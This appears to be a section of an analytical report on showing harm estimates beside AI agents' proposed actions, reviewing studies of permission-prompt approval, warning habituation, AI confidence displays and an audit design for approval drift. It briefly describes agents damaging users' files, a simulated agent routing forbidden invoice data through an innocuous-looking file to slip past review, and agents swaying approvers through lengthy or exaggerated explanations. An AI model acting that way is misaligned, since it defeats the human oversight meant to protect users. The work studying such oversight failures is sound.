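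Jurors' reactions can also affect what a company decides before any trial. Suppose the car company in Viscusi's experiment expects each of the ten deaths to cost it $800,000 in compensation plus the median punitive award. Without a risk analysis, it expects to pay $18 million, less than the $40 million cost of the repair. With an analysis that values a life at $3 million, it expects to pay $108 million. It could then make the repair, which would be a tightening, or never write the analysis.

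Viscusi fears the second response. GM took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and its culture discouraged frank language about safety. Viscusi found no sign that GM had analyzed the risk of the switch, and he suspects that fear of lawsuits was part of the reason, though this is unproven. At $9.1 million per life, preventing the 13 deaths that GM acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, more than the recall's cost of about $100 million.

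## AI systems that state a risk, and how to design them

A car company can choose not to calculate a risk, but an AI system that attaches a harm estimate to every proposal creates a record of the risk each time. A programmer who approves a command marked "7% chance of harm" is on record as having knowingly accepted that risk.

No published experiment appears to have shown people a probability of harm next to an AI agent's proposed action and recorded whether they accepted the action. Researchers have measured how often people approve such actions when no probability is shown, and how people react when an AI system states its confidence in an answer. Advice on displaying a harm estimate has to come from these studies and from the older risk scores.

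### How people answer an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In that study's survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

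A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if only 3% deserved refusal. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

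Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also risked little because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall within sessions may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click faster reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

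Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

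Better information can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the full invoices into a harmless-looking file called report.csv, then later asked to send that file to the auditor.

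Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

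The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the fall from 55% to 24% is large. Out of 120 unsafe and 120 safe requests, volunteers with the last screen refused 37 more unsafe ones and only 7 more safe ones than the first group did. This suggests they were mostly better at recognizing danger, although they may also have been a little more cautious.

The trade-off would look worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe. At the rates in the table, replacing the first screen with the last would stop an average of 0.3 more unsafe requests per 1,000. It would also block about 59 more safe ones and take nearly five more hours.

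None of these screens displayed a probability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found some products that explain why a command is risky, but none that use risk-adaptive screening, which adjusts the amount of review to the estimated risk.

### When an AI system states its confidence

A confidence score of 93% for an AI system's answer implies a 7% chance of error. That differs from a 7% chance of harm, because many errors cause no harm, but people may react to the two figures similarly.

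*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several experiments on confidence. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw a confidence score for each recommendation accepted more of the high-confidence ones than the low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because the low-confidence cases were also difficult for people. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether the AI was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

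If harm estimates work the same way, a programmer who has approved 50 commands without trouble may pay little attention to a 7% estimate on the next one.

Most AI systems express uncertainty in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Participants read the model's explanation but never saw its numerical confidence. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

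Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. Cautious wording seems to help only if it appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong.

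The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments are now old, and the experiments did not compare words with displayed numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models can learn to express their uncertainty in words or numbers about equally well. Numbers are less ambiguous, which matters because patients badly misread words like "common" on drug leaflets.

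A precise harm estimate can still be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If harm estimates have the same flaw, they will be too low for the difficult commands that most need a warning.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field test of AI risk ratings. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool in which a second AI model checked each reply for problems such as flattery or invented facts. The tool flagged each problem with a category and a risk level. Nearly all users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found that this did not necessarily change their behavior. The tool rated conversations, so users had no proposed action to accept or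 refuse.

### Repeated exposure

An AI system's displayed confidence can change how confident people are in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and another 40 alone. In the second stage, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average of about 80%. Roughly 70% of that shift remained in the final stage, without the AI.

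Participants were right 64% of the time on their own, so anyone who fully adopted the AI's confidence would have been overconfident by about 16 points. Telling participants immediately whether each answer was correct weakened the effect. People who approve risky commands rarely get such clear feedback, because a command that did no harm may still have been too risky to approve.

In other experiments, the AI's mistakes changed people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. After answering, participants saw the answer of an AI that said "more sad" too often, and could change their own. Before working with the AI, they called 49.9% of the groups more sad. By the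 last block of trials with it, they called 61.4% more sad in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's response to the same faces.

A person who says "more sad" more often may see more sadness in the faces or may need less of it to give that answer. These percentages can't show which, just as a rise in approvals can't show whether people perceive less risk or are willing to accept more of it.

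*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people can keep making an AI's errors after its help ends. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture. The AI was right about most pictures but always wrong about one type. In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of the pictures of that type, while people without it misclassified 6%. Errors became more common as people used the AI. After its help ended, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. In a third experiment, the error rate hardly fell after the help ended, from 37% to 33%, although about 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

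A warning reduces this effect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave 175 students a similar task. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The error figure did more than the equivalent accuracy figure to stop people from following bad advice and repeating the AI's mistakes later. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between the two wordings, though either one made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than no figure. Like the error figure, a harm estimate tells people what could go wrong, but it describes a single action rather than the AI's overall record.

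People heed warnings less when they see them repeatedly. In a three-week field experiment, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (*Tuning out security warnings*, 2018) found that people followed privacy permission warnings much less often as time passed, but kept following them at a high rate if the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a separate five-day experiment, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to security warnings declined with exposure and partly recovered between workdays.

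This decline in attention is called *habituation*. *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation can spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings, and that making the two look different reduces the problem. A coding agent that repeatedly asks permission to run harmless commands could therefore make users pay less attention when it warns them about a dangerous one.

Habituation and normalization both lead programmers to approve more commands. A habituated programmer no longer notices the 7% risk estimate, while one who has normalized the risk reads the estimate and believes it but doesn't mind. A new color or layout would help only the habituated programmer.

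No study appears to have tested directly whether repeated harm estimates cause normalization. The experiments on repeated exposure measured changes in judgment, confidence, attention or obedience to warnings, but not whether people became willing to accept a higher perceived risk. Normalization could explain the fall in refusals during Anthropic's test, but inattention is a simpler explanation, and the prompts did not display a risk that people could get used to.

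### What to display

**A number or a range.** *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research finding that people make better decisions when they see an estimate with a range than when they see the estimate alone. For a programmer with a 5% threshold, "7%, but possibly 2–20%" may be a reason to look more closely before deciding. But people can also pick whichever end of the range supports what they already want to do, and adding a range doesn't correct an estimate that is too low on average.

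Because people respond strongly to the accuracy they observe, a system could also display its past record, such as "Of 200 earlier commands with this rating, 14 caused harm". This would require careful records of what happened after each approval, and it would take a long time to collect enough cases of rare harms.

**Absolute risk or rank.** A rank helps someone who has time to inspect only the ten riskiest of 100 commands. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept any one command, just as it is for deciding whether to accept a kidney. An approval screen should therefore show the absolute risk, even if the system uses ranks to order the requests.

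**Bands and cut-offs.** Research on habituation supports making the most serious warnings look different, and labels such as "high risk" allow a system to do this. But people may treat 4.9% and 5.1% very differently if the cut-off is 5%. Companies should also check what procedures they attach to a label, as the consent form for kidneys and the manual reviews for mortgages suggest.

The name of a score may matter less than its value. In an experiment on AI systems that answer questions about images, *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gave the same quality score different names, including "AI confidence". People's accuracy and their reliance on wrong answers hardly changed with the name.

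An agent that asks to run a command is already recommending it. Adding a "safe to approve" message could further protect the person who accepts from blame, as a recommendation may have done for Kentucky's judges. McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that a designer should sometimes leave the recommendation out. The person then has to weigh the risk alone, which takes effort, and expertise that many users lack.

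The harm estimate could at least come from a different system than the recommendation. *Safety Nudges*, for example, normally uses a model from a different company to check the chatbot. Elangovan and colleagues did not test whether this makes the ratings more accurate or leads people to trust them more.

"7% chance of harm" leaves out the size of the harm and the benefit of going ahead, which together determine what chance of harm is acceptable. A better message might be "Saves about an hour of work; 7% chance of losing today's orders; backup available".

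No AI experiment in this report tested such a display. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, whether or not that confidence was warranted, so an agent that writes a paragraph about the benefits of its own proposal may win approval through length alone. Limiting the benefit and the harm to one line each would reduce this problem, though the agent could still exaggerate the benefit.

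### When to display it

An approval screen can show the estimate immediately or ask for the person's own judgment first. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined an earlier bail experiment in which people made the most accurate predictions when they gave their own estimate before seeing the score. But in 36% of cases their first estimate was more accurate than the score, and in about a third of those cases, or about 12% of all predictions, seeing the score made their prediction worse.

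Answering first also shows whose answers the AI's advice is likely to change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were least confident in their own answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most confident. But answering first takes time, and people won't write down a probability before each of 200 routine commands, so it makes sense to ask only when the stakes are high. People may also defend their first answer, as child protection teams in Douglas County often did.

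Another design choice is whether to show the estimate every time. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online participants, who each predicted whether 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Everyone gave an initial estimate. Some then always saw a risk score, some saw it at random, some saw it only when a second model predicted that it would improve their estimate, and some never saw it.

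In this table, accuracy is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions, and "high risk" means a prediction above 30%:

| | Never shown | Always shown | Shown at random | Shown when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| Average movement towards the score | – | 32% | 77% | 81% |
| Rated high risk among people who kept the terms | 52.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 22.9% |
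| Rated low risk among people who broke the terms | 36.3% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 51.4% |

Selective display produced the most accurate predictions overall, but participants missed more of the people who went on to break the terms. With about 30% of defendants breaking them, this works out to roughly 10 fewer false alarms and 3 more misses per 100 defendants than always showing the score. Selective display would be the worse choice for anyone who considers a miss more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would weigh misses that heavily when an agent might delete a company's data.

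Noti and Chen also found what they call a *scarcity effect*. In the random group, participants who happened to see the score less often moved further towards it each time they saw it. Noti and Chen suspect that people become habituated to frequent advice, but did not test this.

People who always saw the score also began to imitate it. The scoring model never predicted a risk of zero, and these participants almost never did either. People who saw no score predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate when they did than in their other predictions. People in the selective display condition kept this ability to predict zero accurately.

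If a system shows its harm estimate only when it expects to correct the user, people who understand this can infer from a missing estimate that they are about right, and might take it as permission. A simpler approach is to ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported 84% fewer Claude Code prompts when the agent could act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can do little damage. This protects people only if someone has set up the restrictions correctly.

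### Setting the threshold in advance

A person who chooses a limit before seeing any proposals can't loosen it one case at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such limits work for people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

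One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and left the rest for people to decide. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

Participants who set rules blocked fewer unrequested actions (about 40%) than those who reviewed everything (60%) or had AI review (54%), although the difference from AI review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same kinds of actions among people who reviewed everything.

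It is unclear why the rules made people more permissive. Perhaps participants felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Firm rules ("allow" or "never") settled 46 of the unrequested actions in advance and blocked 31 of them (67%), whereas people refused only 33% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants who chose "never" were probably more cautious anyway, so the comparison exaggerates how much a firm rule would help everyone else.

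Nobody in this study set a numerical limit. A company could set one by refusing every command with a harm estimate above 5%, but a single limit would be too strict for test files and too lax for customer records. A separate limit for each kind of consequence would fit the acceptance threshold better.

Who sets the limit also matters. The user usually knows most about the benefit of a command, while the company or its customers may suffer most of the harm. An employee who sets the limit alone may ignore some of that harm, and a manager who sets it may not see what users lose when a command is refused. As a compromise, the company could set a maximum limit and let users choose a stricter one.

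Someone must also revisit the limit whenever the estimates change. If a new model gives estimates half as high for the same commands, an unchanged 5% limit will allow twice the risk. The US panel on heart disease lowered its statin thresholds for this reason when it adopted a new calculator.

### An audit for drift

Even a good display needs monitoring. Suppose an AI agent asks a company's staff to approve 1,000 commands a month, and 200 of them have a harm estimate of 5–10%. In the first three months, staff accept 40% of the commands in that range. A year later, they accept 60%. Throughout, 7.5% of the accepted commands cause harm.

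The company now has 27 harmful commands per quarter in this band instead of 18, although the harm rate has not changed. Because the rate is constant, staff probably have not discovered that the estimates are far too high, and there is no sign that they have become better at picking the safe commands. With so few incidents, however, the margin of error for the change in the harm rate is about 4 percentage points.

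The rise in acceptance has many possible causes. Deadlines may have become tighter, which raises the benefit of accepting. The agent may be proposing commands whose damage is easier to undo. New employees may have replaced more cautious ones. Staff may also ignore the number, disbelieve it, or no longer be worried by it.

Now suppose that from the start, the company had hidden the number in a random fifth of these requests while still recording it. Here are two possible results:

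| Acceptance in the 5–10% band | First quarter, displayed | First quarter, hidden | A year later, displayed | A year later, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays the same | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| The gap closes | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In both cases, showing the number initially lowered acceptance by 20 points. If the gap between requests with the number shown and those with it hidden stays the same, the number still discourages people as much as before, and something else has raised acceptance for all requests. The company should then look at deadlines, staffing and the mix of commands. If the gap closes, people have stopped reacting to the number. Tighter deadlines can't easily explain that, because they would also have raised acceptance when the number was hidden.

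The company would need a full quarter of data to see the difference. With 480 displayed and 120 hidden requests in each quarter, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 14 points. With one month from each period, it would be about 24 points, which is larger than the effect. These margins are correct only if each decision is independent, so the company will need more data if a few employees make most of the decisions.

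If the gap closes, the cause could be habituation, distrust of the system, or normalization. To tell these apart, the company could take a small random sample of requests and ask the employees who decided them what number the screen displayed and how likely they thought harm was. Employees who can't remember the number have probably become habituated to it. Those who remember 7% but believe 2% don't trust the system. If they remember 7%, believe it, and accept more often than people with the same belief did a year earlier, that is evidence of normalization.

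Normalization may still be happening even if the gap doesn't change. Staff who have got used to 7% risks may also accept more requests when the number is hidden, because they can guess that such commands are somewhat risky. Raji and Liu warn about this carryover. To address it, the company could randomly assign some teams to see the number in 90% of cases and others in 10%. If acceptance then rises faster among the teams that see the number more often, exposure to the number is a likely cause.

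With the estimate hidden on 120 requests in the first quarter, staff would accept about 24 more of them than if they had seen it, and about two of those 24 commands would cause harm. The company should therefore limit the audit to damage it can repair, and never hide a warning about a severe harm. It should also display a notice that the estimate has been withheld, so that nobody takes a blank space as a sign of safety.
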